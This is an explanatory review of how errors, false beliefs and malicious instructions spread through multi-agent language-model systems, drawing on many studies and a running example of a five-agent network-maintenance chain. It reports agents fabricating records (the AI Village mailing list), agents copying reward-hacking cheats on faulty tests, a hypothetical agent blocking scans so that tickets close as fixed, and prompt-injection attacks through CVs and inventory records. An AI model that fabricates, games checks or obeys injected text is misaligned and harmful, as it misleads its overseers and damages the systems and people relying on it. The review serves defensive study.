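In the most thorough use of this method, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared clean runs of six kinds of workflow with paired runs that contained a planted error. The clean runs didn't have to be correct, because the researchers measured how much the planted error changed each message. A change can be an improvement, so they scored the severity of the errors in each version separately.

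Two clean runs of the same task can also differ, because a model's output varies. Yu and colleagues turned off the randomness in the models' word choice for the runs they compared message by message. Repeating measurements also helps. Their estimates of how strongly each agent reacted to a change varied only about a fifth as much when based on 100 measurements as when based on five.

A planted error may still behave differently from a natural one. A model's own mistake usually fits the surrounding text, and a similar model may well rate it as plausible. A planted error can clash with the next sentence, which makes it easier to catch.

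### When a model is the judge

A large experiment produces thousands of messages, so researchers usually have another model decide whether two of them differ in meaning. They can avoid this by planting text that a program can search for. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used a random codeword in some of its tests. The search is exact, but it misses any altered form of the codeword. The codeword is also meaningless, so agents have no reason to doubt it.

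Yu and colleagues checked their judge more carefully than most. They had GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 grade 200 pairs of texts, each under two differently worded sets of instructions. The two models' agreement was 0.93 on factual errors and 0.75 on invented content, where 1 is perfect agreement. They were less consistent about whether a text was faithful to its sources. The researchers then used a DeepSeek model as the main judge to save money. Its agreement with the average of the other two was 0.87 on factual errors but only 0.60 on invented content. No people took part in this check, so a mistake that GPT and Claude share would count as the right answer.

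The check also doesn't validate an earlier set of scores, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. The judge that produced those scores received a description of the planted error and an instruction to ignore it. The description may have led the judge to report differences it would otherwise have missed.

Judges also accept claims they should reject. Xie and colleagues compared GPT-4o mini's judgments with human labels and found that it marked 20.5% of the unsupported statements as supported. Their percentages are consistent with a test of only 52 statements, so the true rate could be quite different. A judge that relies on a list of reference facts can make the opposite mistake and mark a true claim as unsupported because it isn't on the list.

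### Chains that remove unsupported claims

*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging results. The researchers followed errors that the models made themselves in 500 experiments, half with chains of two agents and half with chains of three. The agents used GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3 70B to write about ten subjects, from photosynthesis to the Roman Empire. Each agent received the original question and every earlier answer. The design also includes chains of five and seven agents and tests with planted errors, but the paper gives no results for them.

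Software split the 1,250 answers into single claims and scored each from 0 (fully supported) to 1 (unsupported), combining a comparison with reference facts and a model's judgement. The average score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last in the chains of three, and from 0.413 to 0.345 in the chains of two. A separate measure of factual accuracy fell slightly over three agents, from 0.789 to 0.769.

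Changes to individual claims explain how both scores could fall. From one agent to the next, the receiving agent corrected 35.2% of the tracked claims, made 19.4% less wrong, left 21.3% unchanged and made 7.3% worse. Another 11.4% disappeared, and 3.8% were true claims that the receiving agent distorted or removed. An answer with fewer claims has fewer unsupported ones. Losing claims may be fine in an essay on black holes, but if a host inventory loses the entry for a machine, that machine may not get updated.

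The score may also have fallen partly because of which model went last. GPT-5.3 evidently wrote every first answer in the main experiment and Llama every third one, since Llama's average score matches the average for the third position to six decimal places. GPT-5.3 had the worst score of the three models and Llama the best, so the chain would have seemed to improve even if no agent had corrected anything.

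Another test varied the order of the models. Chains that ended with GPT-5.3 finished at 0.326 and 0.338, compared with about 0.418 when the same model went first. Going last seems to help in itself, probably because the agent has earlier answers to work from. Ending with Llama lowered the score by roughly another 0.07. The paper doesn't give the number of runs behind this test, and it reports two different sets of scores for the same comparison system, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

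### One false statement in six frameworks

Xie and colleagues found almost the reverse. They tested six popular frameworks (software kits for building agent systems), with three or four agents in each. LangChain and MetaGPT pass work from one agent to the next, LangGraph and CrewAI have a coordinator, and AutoGen and CAMEL put all the agents in a shared conversation. The researchers added a plausible but outdated notice about a data source to the first agent's standing instructions. In five of the frameworks, every agent eventually repeated or relied on the notice. In LangChain, 89.2% did on average. A reviewer agent did not reliably stop the spread.

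The model was especially likely to accept the error in that test because a company uses standing instructions to tell an agent how to do its job, so the model has good reason to follow them. The researchers also planted false claims in ordinary messages, with different wording, and counted how often the claims appeared in the final result.

| Wording of the false claim | CrewAI | The other five frameworks |
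|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | 0–3% | Mostly under 12%, but 47% in one case |
| Presented as company policy or as approved by an administrator | 32–52% | 85–100% |
| Presented as an urgent security matter | 33–47% | 77–100% |

Each percentage comes from 60 runs. The wording made far more difference than the framework, though CrewAI resisted much better than LangGraph, which has the same basic arrangement. An attacker could exploit the effect of wording, and a careless agent could produce it by accident. If the scanning agent writes that the orders server is "confirmed as a test machine", later agents will probably question the label less than if it writes "probably unused".

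How far an error spread also depended on which agent received it first. A false claim planted with the coordinator reached all the agents in both CrewAI and LangGraph, while one planted with a worker reached only 15.9% of them in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph.

To describe the spread, Xie and colleagues borrow from models of epidemics. Let s be the chance that an agent currently relies on the false claim, β the chance that one message containing the claim wins over an agent that reads it, and δ the chance that an agent drops the claim in a given round. If the agent reads messages from agents 1, 2 and so on, then

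next s = (1 − δ)s + (1 − s)[1 − (1 − βs₁)(1 − βs₂)…]

The first part is the chance that the agent already relied on the claim and still does. The second is the chance that it didn't, but at least one message has now led it to. With β = 0.4, an agent that reads one colleague's false message has a 40% chance of adopting the claim. If three colleagues repeat it, the chance is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%, even if all three got it from the same source.

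The researchers derive a warning sign from this equation. A small error should grow when βρ is greater than δ, where ρ measures how strongly the agents feed messages back to one another. For five agents that all read one another, ρ is 4. For a coordinator with four workers, it is 2. In a one-way line, no message comes back, so ρ is 0 and the warning never applies. Yet in the researchers' test of a five-agent line, the codeword reached 92% of the agents. The rule detects runaway growth in loops, so a company's simple chain can pass it and still spread an error to most of its agents.

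The equation closely reproduced the observed spread in most arrangements, but a good fit was likely because it had two adjustable numbers and only four points to match for each arrangement. Xie and colleagues also argue that late correction is harder. Their evidence is the amount of contaminated work that had built up before they intervened, which averaged 1.0 rounds at the second step and 3.9 at the sixth. That amount would grow with delay even if late correction were no harder.

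### Two maps for each agent

The equation uses the same β for every agent in a system. Yu and colleagues instead measure each agent separately and use the results to predict the whole system's behavior. They call their model REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents).

REPA describes each agent with two maps. The first, A, relates changes in the messages sent to an agent to changes in the input it actually works from. The second, M, relates changes in that input to changes in the agent's output. An agent can look robust only because the error never reached it, and the two maps distinguish this from an agent that received the error and resisted it. If the planning agent reads only the status field, then a false sentence in the notes barely changes its input. A is close to zero for that sentence, and the test does not show how the planning agent would have used it.

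The judge scores every change from 0 to 1 for each of four kinds of error: factual errors, invented content, unfaithfulness to sources and irrelevance. Each map is therefore a small table of numbers, since a factual error in the input may come out partly as irrelevant text. With only one kind of error, each map is a single number:

change in input = A × change in the message received

change in output = M × change in input

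The maps multiply along a line of agents. If a planted error changes the first agent's input by 1 and that agent has M = 0.9, its output changes by 0.9. If the second and third agents each have A = 0.8 and M = 0.5, each multiplies the change by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the final output changes by 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 0.14.

If the third agent also reads the first agent's message directly, with A = 0.6 for that route, the direct route adds 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.27, and the total change rises to 0.41. REPA adds up every route from the planted error to the final answer in this way. The maps contain no negative numbers, so changes that arrive by different routes cannot cancel out. Other evidence that helps an agent resist an error can appear only as a smaller A or M.

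REPA measures how much the content changes, not whether it ends up right, so these numbers are not correction rates. A report can still reach the right conclusion after many changes, and a single altered digit can make an otherwise identical report wrong.

Yu and colleagues fitted the maps on one set of questions and made predictions for another. REPA ranked the test conditions well by how far errors spread. Its rankings correlated with the measured ones at 0.83 to 0.85, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.36 to 0.58 for a simpler model that went straight from the planted error to the final answer. REPA was much worse at predicting the amount of spread. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, hardly better than the simpler model's 0.25 to 0.26. These are also the results that depend on the judge with the hint.

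In ten subject areas, the correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. The model can also trace a failure back to its source. When the researchers disabled the first agent in a workflow, REPA identified it 77% of the time, compared with 43% for a method that measured how much each agent's output had changed. Only a test with faults elsewhere in the workflow would show whether a company could rely on this.

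### An error that every agent reads

The study's main result requires only a count of right answers, not the two maps. The questions came from HotpotQA, a collection in which each answer depends on facts from several Wikipedia articles. Yu and colleagues ran three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen models in six workflows: a line, a vote, a debate, a hierarchy, a loop with feedback and a group in which all agents exchange messages. They planted a factual error, such as a wrong date or name, either in the material all the agents received or in only one agent's input.

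The shared error cut accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the model. The error at one agent cut it by about 2 to 4 points. The largest model gave the most correct answers on clean material in every set-up, but the shared error still lowered its accuracy by 21 to 33 points. With the 14-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell from 38% to 8% in the group where all agents exchange messages, but only from 34% to 28% in the feedback loop.

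When one agent has the wrong date, the others still have the right one and can contradict it. If they all have the wrong date, asking a second agent only returns the same error. The comparison is slightly uneven, since a shared error enters the system at several points and a local one at a single point. It is still the relevant comparison for a company, because an error in a source that several agents use also enters at several points.

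The company's inventory is such a source. While the wrong label on the orders server exists only in the scanning agent's message, another agent can look up the server in the inventory and find a record that doesn't support the label. Once the scanning agent writes the label into the inventory, every agent that looks up the server gets the same wrong status, even if it is trying to check the label. If five agents read that record and agree, their agreement is no stronger evidence than one agent's reading. The fixing agent would learn more by looking at recent orders on the server itself, because that evidence doesn't come from the scanning agent.

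The 16 to 27 points don't carry over directly to a database, because each HotpotQA question depended on the material the researchers had altered, while one wrong row among 8,000 hosts affects only the jobs that use it. Sharing also helps, because one correction to the inventory reaches every agent that reads it afterwards. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), a review of medical agents, reports a similar pattern from a different benchmark, where systems with a shared pool of information were the most vulnerable to spreading errors.

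### Errors that nobody planted

In *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Barrak (2025) traced mistakes that agents made themselves, rather than planted ones, through a pipeline of three agents. A planner proposes an answer, an executor works on the question after seeing the planner's answer, and a critic reviews the result. The agents answered 673 multiple-choice questions covering programming, logic and school examinations. Because each question had a known answer, Barrak could label every step as a repair, a harm (a right answer made wrong) or neither. Eight versions of the pipeline used different combinations of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a Claude Sonnet model.

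The planners' error rates ranged from under 1%, for Gemini on programming, to 40%, for GPT-4o on the examination questions. Later agents made few changes. Their repair rates ranged from 1.3% to 10.0% and their harm rates from 0.25% to 1.9%, though the paper doesn't make clear what these are percentages of. Over all eight versions, the planners gave 901 wrong answers out of 5,384, and about 690 answers were wrong at the end, so the two later agents together removed a net 23% of the errors. That is a modest share, given that each could read the question and answer it afresh.

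Barrak concludes that the planner matters most. This result comes partly from the method. The planner sees each question first, so if a question is too hard for all three agents, the method records the failure as the planner's.

The paper also attributes large gains to structured handoffs. On the programming questions, a line of three Claude agents scored 61.4% without structured handoffs and 97.6% with them. But the Claude planners in the structured version were already right 96% of the time before any handoff, while the same model working alone scored 53.5%. Most of the gain must therefore have come from the way the structured version asked for the first answer. On the logic questions, switching to the structured version made practically no difference to the same line of agents. These results are weak support for structured handoffs, but they suggest that clear instructions to the first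 agent can prevent many errors.

### How the arrangement changes the outcome

If later agents repair so little, another option is to arrange the agents so that errors have fewer ways to spread. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) introduced faults into the messages between agents and compared three arrangements. With faulty messages, a line of agents completed 3.3% of its tasks and a hierarchy completed 3.2%. A flat arrangement, in which a worker's results also reached later agents by a second, direct route, completed 53.0%. In REPA's terms, a second route adds to the damage if it carries the error, but the large advantage here appeared when that route already carried the information later agents needed.

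Almost all the failures that the second route prevented would have given some sign. In a matched set of runs, the flat arrangement failed 32.1% of the time and the line 94.6%. Of those failures, 51.6% were silent in the flat arrangement and 18.6% in the line. Multiplying these figures gives silent failures in about 17% of all runs for the flat arrangement and 18% for the line. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports 29,000 runs in this experiment, with no immediate signal in 21% of failures overall.

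Hierarchies did badly in that experiment but did best in another. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) summarises a study by Huang and colleagues in which some of the agents were deliberately clumsy or malicious. A hierarchy lost 5.5% of its performance, compared with 10.5% and 23.7% for two other arrangements. The results from CrewAI and LangGraph suggest why both findings can be right. A coordinator can compare a faulty worker's output with other workers' output and reject it. That comparison isn't possible if the coordinator itself is wrong or if the only message carrying the evidence arrives damaged.

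An agent that merges information from several routes can also lose some of it. *AgentCollabBench* (2026) tested whether instructions and marked pieces of data survive several handoffs. Agents that combined several inputs tended to drop a restriction that only a minority of the inputs mentioned, a problem that doesn't arise when agents are arranged in a single line. For example, if only one of three reports includes the restriction that the orders server must stay on during business hours, the merged report may omit it. The arrangement of the agents explained between 7% and 40% of the variation in what survived, so most of the variation had other causes.

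In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest comparison, testing 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement on six sets of tasks that require tools or many steps. They report that agents working independently amplified errors 17.2 times, while a central coordinator limited this to 4.4 times. Both figures estimate extra work, based on how much text the agents produced, rather than the number of wrong results. Counted by task, the error ratio was only about 1.1 to 1.3.

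The kind of task mattered more than those ratios suggest. On financial analysis, which divides neatly into parts, a coordinated group did 80.8% better than a single agent. On planning tasks in which each step limits the next, every multi-agent arrangement did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. The five-agent chain includes both kinds of work. Scanning subnets divides easily, but ranking, planning and fixing depend on one another, so a company might do better to give those three jobs to a single agent that can still see the scan results.

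### Why the results disagree

Later agents removed many bad claims in one experiment, but in another they all repeated a false notice. Much of this difference comes from what the agents could read and what the researchers counted.

| Study | Source of the error | What later agents could read | What the researchers counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamshidi and colleagues | The models' own mistakes | The question and all earlier answers | Unsupported claims |
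| Xie and colleagues | A false instruction or message | Earlier work, a coordinator's messages or a shared conversation | Agents or final results that relied on the claim |
| Yu and colleagues | An altered fact in shared or local material | Whatever the workflow supplied | Changes in content and right answers |
| Barrak | The models' own mistakes | The question and earlier answers | Right answers |
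| *When Messages Go Wrong* | Faulty messages | One route or two, depending on the arrangement | Completed tasks |

An agent asked about photosynthesis can check an earlier answer against what the model learned in training. It has no such knowledge of where a company keeps its data, so an outdated notice about a data source is much harder to doubt. The same is true of the orders server, because a model could not have learned in training what that machine does.

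The same run can also score well on one measure and badly on another. If an agent deletes a doubtful sentence, the score for unsupported claims improves, but the answer may become less complete. An agent can repeat a false notice, spreading the false claim, and still solve the maths problem correctly.

Most of these experiments also differ greatly from a company network. They mainly use questions with known answers, a handful of agents, and models that are smaller or older than those a company would choose in late 2026. Yu and colleagues tested only Qwen models, and some of their set-ups answered fewer than 40% of the questions correctly even without a planted error. Stronger models might resist a false message better, but the largest Qwen model's losses give little reason to expect that they would help much when the error is in shared material.

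Agents on a live network can inspect the machine a message describes, which most of the agents in these experiments could not do. They can also do lasting damage before anyone compares two runs. Reid and colleagues list several gaps that the available controls depend on filling, including the evaluation of multi-agent systems. None of these experiments changed a record in a working company inventory and then let agents switch machines off.

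## False agreement and false records

Before shutting down the orders server, the company could ask three more agents whether it is unused and go ahead only if all three say yes. Their agreement adds little evidence if the agents tend to make the same mistake. False consensus is agreement among several agents on a wrong answer, which makes the answer look reliable.

### How much agreement is worth

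Suppose each of three checkers misses 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, the chance that all three miss a given error is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If the checkers are identical, they miss the same 10% of errors, so the second and third checks catch nothing that the first missed.

Real checkers fall between these extremes. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) had 28 language models approve or reject claims, maths solutions, programs and answers to general questions. They estimated the correlation between the models' judgements, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. Repeated runs of one model had a median correlation of 1.00, and a vote among three runs was hardly better than a single run. Open models from different families (groups of related models, usually from one developer) had an average correlation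 of about 0.6. The middle row of this table shows the results of Li and Hai's statistical model at that correlation.

| Three checkers that each miss 10% of errors | Errors in every 1,000 that all three miss |
|---|---|
| Independent | 1 |
| Correlation of 0.6 | 22 |
| Identical | 100 |

Adding more checkers doesn't solve the problem. As the number of agents grows, the error rate of a majority vote approaches

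Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

where p is each agent's accuracy, ρ is the correlation, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. For agents that are right 90% of the time, with a correlation of 0.6, the limit is 4.9%. Even an unlimited number of them would only halve the error rate of one.

Models often give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, while random choices among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. In a second set of answers, from 349 models and with more options per question, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more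 accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

Some of this agreement probably comes from the questions, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the rest. Accurate models may fail mainly on questions with such a trap. Company data also contains traps, such as the word "test" in the orders server's name, which could mislead any model that reads it.

When several models make the same mistake, they can outvote a model that has the right answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%. The best single model was right on 90.5%.

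Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expresses the loss as a number of independent votes. If n judges have an average correlation r between their errors, they are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

votes. Kohli had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their average correlation was 0.39, on a simpler measure than the one Li and Hai used, so the nine were worth about 2.2 votes. However many judges the panel had, it could never be worth more than 1/r, or 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and included many sentences on which those people disagreed, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings.

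### Agents that read one another's answers

The models in these studies answered separately. In a group chat, an agent that had the right answer may give it up after reading what the others wrote.

Whether a model adopts the majority's answer depends heavily on how plausible that answer is. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) tested six recent models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model first filled the gap in a sentence 100 times. It then chose between words after reading that other participants had all picked a word other than its most common answer. If the model had sometimes written that word itself, one other participant raised the word's share of the answers by 22 percentage points, and ten raised it by 49. If the model had never written the word, ten participants raised its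 share by 30 points when its meaning was close to that of the model's most common answer, but had no effect when the meaning was far off.

The sentences had no single right answer, so giving way was often reasonable. The pattern is still a concern in the case of the orders server, because "unused" is a plausible description of it. A group of agents would probably persuade nobody with an implausible claim, such as that the server is a printer.

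Models are less likely to go along with others when a question has one right answer. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026), 12 open models read seven unanimous wrong answers and adopted them 13.3% of the time, or 6.7% when they reasoned before answering. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) casts doubt on some tests of this kind, because a model that recognises the test may be reproducing its well-known result. The models it tested ignored a unanimous wrong majority in a version of Solomon Asch's conformity experiment. When the researchers named the experiment, one of the models, gpt-oss-120B, followed the majority 83% of the time, sometimes after stating the correct answer.

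Arguments and invented evidence have a stronger effect than bare answers. In *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively*, Xu, An and colleagues (2026) had groups of agents argue for a false answer with made-up support. OpenAI's GPT-5 got 17.6% of questions wrong on its own and 36.0% wrong after such a discussion. It gave up 27% of its originally right answers during the discussion, but 3% when it saw only a stored summary of the discussion. For Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, the figures were 67% and 48%, so models differ greatly in how far a false belief persists in memory.

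Conformity can also keep a whole group in the wrong position. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, simulated groups of 50 copies of one model that repeatedly chose between two opinions after seeing everyone else's choice. For nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, one equation described the chance that an agent chooses the first opinion:

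P = ½[tanh(β(m + h)) + 1]

Here m is the share of agents holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second, β is the strength of the majority's pull, and h is the model's own leaning. With β = 2 and h = 0.1, an agent in an evenly divided group chooses the first opinion 60% of the time. If 45 of the 50 agents hold the second opinion, m is −0.8 and the chance falls to 6%. The group then stays with the second opinion, although every agent in it leans toward the first.

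In one test, the researchers added 35 agents that never changed their opinion. The group of 50 switched sides and did not switch back after the researchers removed the 35. These agents had no memory and no evidence to look up, so a group that could inspect the orders server might recover more easily.

### The contact list that never existed

The AI Village is a public experiment in which agents pursue a shared goal for weeks. Each agent has its own computer, internet access and a memory file that it writes itself, and they share a group chat that people can join. In May 2025 their goal was to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. *The Story of the World's First AI-Organized Event*, the AI Village organisers' own account, describes how four agents prepared the event: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.

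o3 had already invented a budget and a phone. It then invented a mailing list of 93 people and told Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file and made an empty one called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93", after the title of the story. All four agents spent the next four days trying to recover the list. Several people told them repeatedly that it did not exist and never had, but they kept searching.

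Opus eventually tried to rebuild the list from its mailbox, and ended up with the addresses of the agents and the project's help desk. Sonnet made a similar list that included three venues, and o3 later added some media outlets. After four days the agents accepted that there had never been a list. The event went ahead on 18 June, and 23 people came.

Inventing the list was o3's mistake, and it would have been an ordinary fabrication if o3 had been working alone. AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports that o3 often made up placeholder details, such as an account name, and later treated them as real. The organisers did not see this habit in the other agents.

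The shared file contained no names, so the other agents should have treated it as evidence that the list didn't exist. But it had "Export-93" in its name, which made it look like what was left of a real list. An agent that opened it could easily conclude that the names had gone missing, and would then search for them without asking whether they had ever existed.

Stored memory helped the belief survive correction. An agent's memory file is part of its input at the start of every session, so a correction in the chat conflicted with the agent's own notes. The agents also believed that their sign-up form had received responses and lost them. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* reproduces a message in which an organiser told them that one of them had probably made this up and that they had all then recorded it in memory.

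In *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich followed the Village as an outside observer and found that repeated summarizing removed expressions of doubt from the agents' notes, which can also happen in ARTEMIS's session summaries. Kozobarich also describes agents that spent a day looking for a document that did not exist and took a human's correction as an attempt to deceive them, although their logs were evidence only that they had searched for it.

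Nobody reran the event without the empty file or without the memories, so the case can't show how much each contributed. A controlled experiment in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers some help. It grouped one agent that promoted a false claim with five that did not. The agents exchanged messages, kept private memories, and searched a small simulated web to which they could add articles. When asked directly, models accepted at most 9% of the claims. After ten rounds of interaction, average acceptance was 35% for Claude Sonnet 5, 50% for GPT-5.5 and over 90% for some Qwen models.

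The researchers then removed the promoter halfway through but left its articles and the other agents' memories in place. In the two small models they tested this way, acceptance changed by less than one percentage point. In a separate test, acceptance was 84% without corrections, 57% after the researchers added articles refuting the claim, and 28% after they sent a correction to every agent. The claims concerned invented things, such as products and places, so the agents had no outside source to check. Accepting the only available articles was a more reasonable mistake than continuing to look for the list.

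A company that corrects the orders server's inventory record should therefore correct the agents' saved notes too. Otherwise an agent that still has "unused test machine" in its memory could write the label back into the inventory a week later. Recording where each entry came from would make the repeated error easier to notice.

False beliefs can also guide much larger groups of agents. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files during the incident, and that a false belief about how they were scored guided much of their work.

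### Mixing models from different companies

The AI Village group included models from three companies, and all the models searched for the list. Companies often hope to avoid shared mistakes by using different models, but this could not help much here because the agents were reading the same chat and file name instead of checking o3's claim separately.

Using different models has helped when each judged the same work separately and one objection was enough to stop it. *Viva La Vida* (2026) describes a search for mathematical proofs in which models from two companies checked each attempt. In three of 12 cases, a Google Gemini model approved a supposed solution to an open problem, and an OpenAI GPT model rejected it. The GPT model approved nothing in the 12 cases, so it would have blocked the same three on its own. Using both helped because nobody had to know in advance which model was too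 lenient.

Using judges from different model families brings a modest gain on average. *SynthAVE* (2026) tested a panel of 21 judges and found that their errors correlated at 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. By Kohli's formula, three judges from one family are worth about 1.5 independent votes, and three from different families about 1.8. Li and Hai found no clear effect of family on how often models approved the same bad work, after adjusting for the models' ability and the type of task. A company would learn more by measuring which of its models fail on the same cases than by counting suppliers.

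Agents in mixed teams may also side with their own group, a problem that uniform teams lack. Soffer and colleagues told models which group each participant belonged to. The groups were model families, humans and AIs, or arbitrary colours. Models followed a wrong majority 16.7% of the time when it came from their own group and 7.6% of the time when it came from another. When a single outsider contradicted their group with the right answer, they followed their group more often, 21.4% of the time. By contrast, in Asch's experiments with people, one ally who gave the right answer cut conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. Most of the group effects disappeared when the models reasoned before answering, so agents that reason by default should be less prone to them.

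### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can copy one another's methods as well as beliefs. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct program failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy that test, and an agent could stop and report the fault instead.

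In the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code. Software labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it did not, so cheats were recorded as good work and honest solutions as failures. Most experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Of its agents, 7% cheated when they worked alone, 94% when they saw a teammate's accepted cheat, and 4% when they saw only honest work.

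Agents also cheated when they had no example to copy. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. With that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and instructions without the sentence.

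Agents copied cheats even after a reviewer had caught them. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. A rejected entry still shows working code that passes the faulty test, and the record contains no other code that does. In another experiment, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%.

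Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, with no labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents submitted honest work. On the first of two problems, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of agents without one.

Copying doesn't explain all of the cheating. In the first round after the planted cheat, only its six neighbours could have seen it, but about 21 of the 191 unplanted agents in a network (11%) cheated. Another of Vaid's experiments suggests that seeing honest teammates fail also leads agents to cheat. When agents saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test, 14% cheated, compared with none of those that saw an empty record. The spread also depends heavily on the task, since no agents in the networks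 cheated on the second problem. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

How often agents cheated depended heavily on the model. With GPT-4.1, 9% of agents cheated when the record held no accepted cheat and 86% when it held one. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the figures were 17% and 58%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study in which the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so these results don't make one company's models a safe choice.

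An agent that reports the fault can protect the others if it warns them early enough. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one already accepted in the record. Vaid therefore recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests.

The five-agent chain could develop a similar problem. Suppose the ticket system marks a weakness as "fixed" whenever the next scan doesn't find it. One copy of the fixing agent might meet that condition by blocking the scanner's access to the machine. Other copies that read the closed ticket could then do the same, and the reporting agent would count every blocked scan as a repair.

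## Malicious instructions and private data that travel between agents

Most of the errors described so far came from the agents themselves. A person can also cause one deliberately by putting text where an agent will read it, such as in a support ticket, an e-mail or a machine's inventory record. Such text is called a prompt injection when the agent wrongly treats it as an instruction. It can lead the agent to take a harmful action or send out private data, though agents also leak data without being attacked.

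### Why models confuse data with instructions

A company might use a language model to score job applications. The software joins the company's instructions and a candidate's CV into one text, and the model works from all of it. A candidate who hides a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve the application may well get an interview. The example comes from *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025) by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre.

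In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never runs the data. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next piece of text from all the text before it, whoever wrote it. Developers can train a model to prioritize their instructions, or mark which passages are data, but these measures only make the model less likely to follow an attacker's instructions. David C doubts that anyone will ever fully prevent this kind of attack, called prompt injection. Filters that look for known phrases are especially weak, because an attacker can keep rewording a request.

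An agent can't ignore every instruction in its data, because many of them are useful. A software maker's notice may include an instruction to back up a database before installing an update, and a planning agent that ignored it could cause real damage.

### How a chain gives an attacker more access

A company can limit the damage by giving very little access to any agent that reads outside text. This works well for an agent on its own, but an agent in a chain can pass the text to another agent with much more access.

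In the chain of five agents, suppose a contractor can edit the descriptions of machines in the inventory but cannot change any machine's settings. The contractor adds an instruction to one description, asking for a change that would open the machine to outsiders. The scanning agent has read-only credentials, so it cannot make the change, but it copies the description into its notes. The planning agent mistakes the instruction for a requirement and adds it to the plan. The fixing agent, which can alter machines across the network, then makes the change.

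The fixing agent is a confused deputy: it uses its own permissions to carry out a request from someone who lacks them. Every permission check succeeds because the fixing agent has the right to change settings, and by then the request looks like any other line of the plan. Reid and colleagues point out that developers generally don't train models to question the authority of whoever sends them a request. Programmers can fix this flaw in an ordinary program, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable".

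In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) tested an orchestrator that had access controls on private employee records. They found that a single planted text could extract the records with all five models except Claude Sonnet 4.

The wrong label on the orders server could cause as much harm as the contractor's instruction, but it was an honest mistake. An attacker can choose the most damaging action and the wording that later agents are most likely to accept. In the experiment by Xie and colleagues, for example, false claims spread far more often when they looked like company policy.

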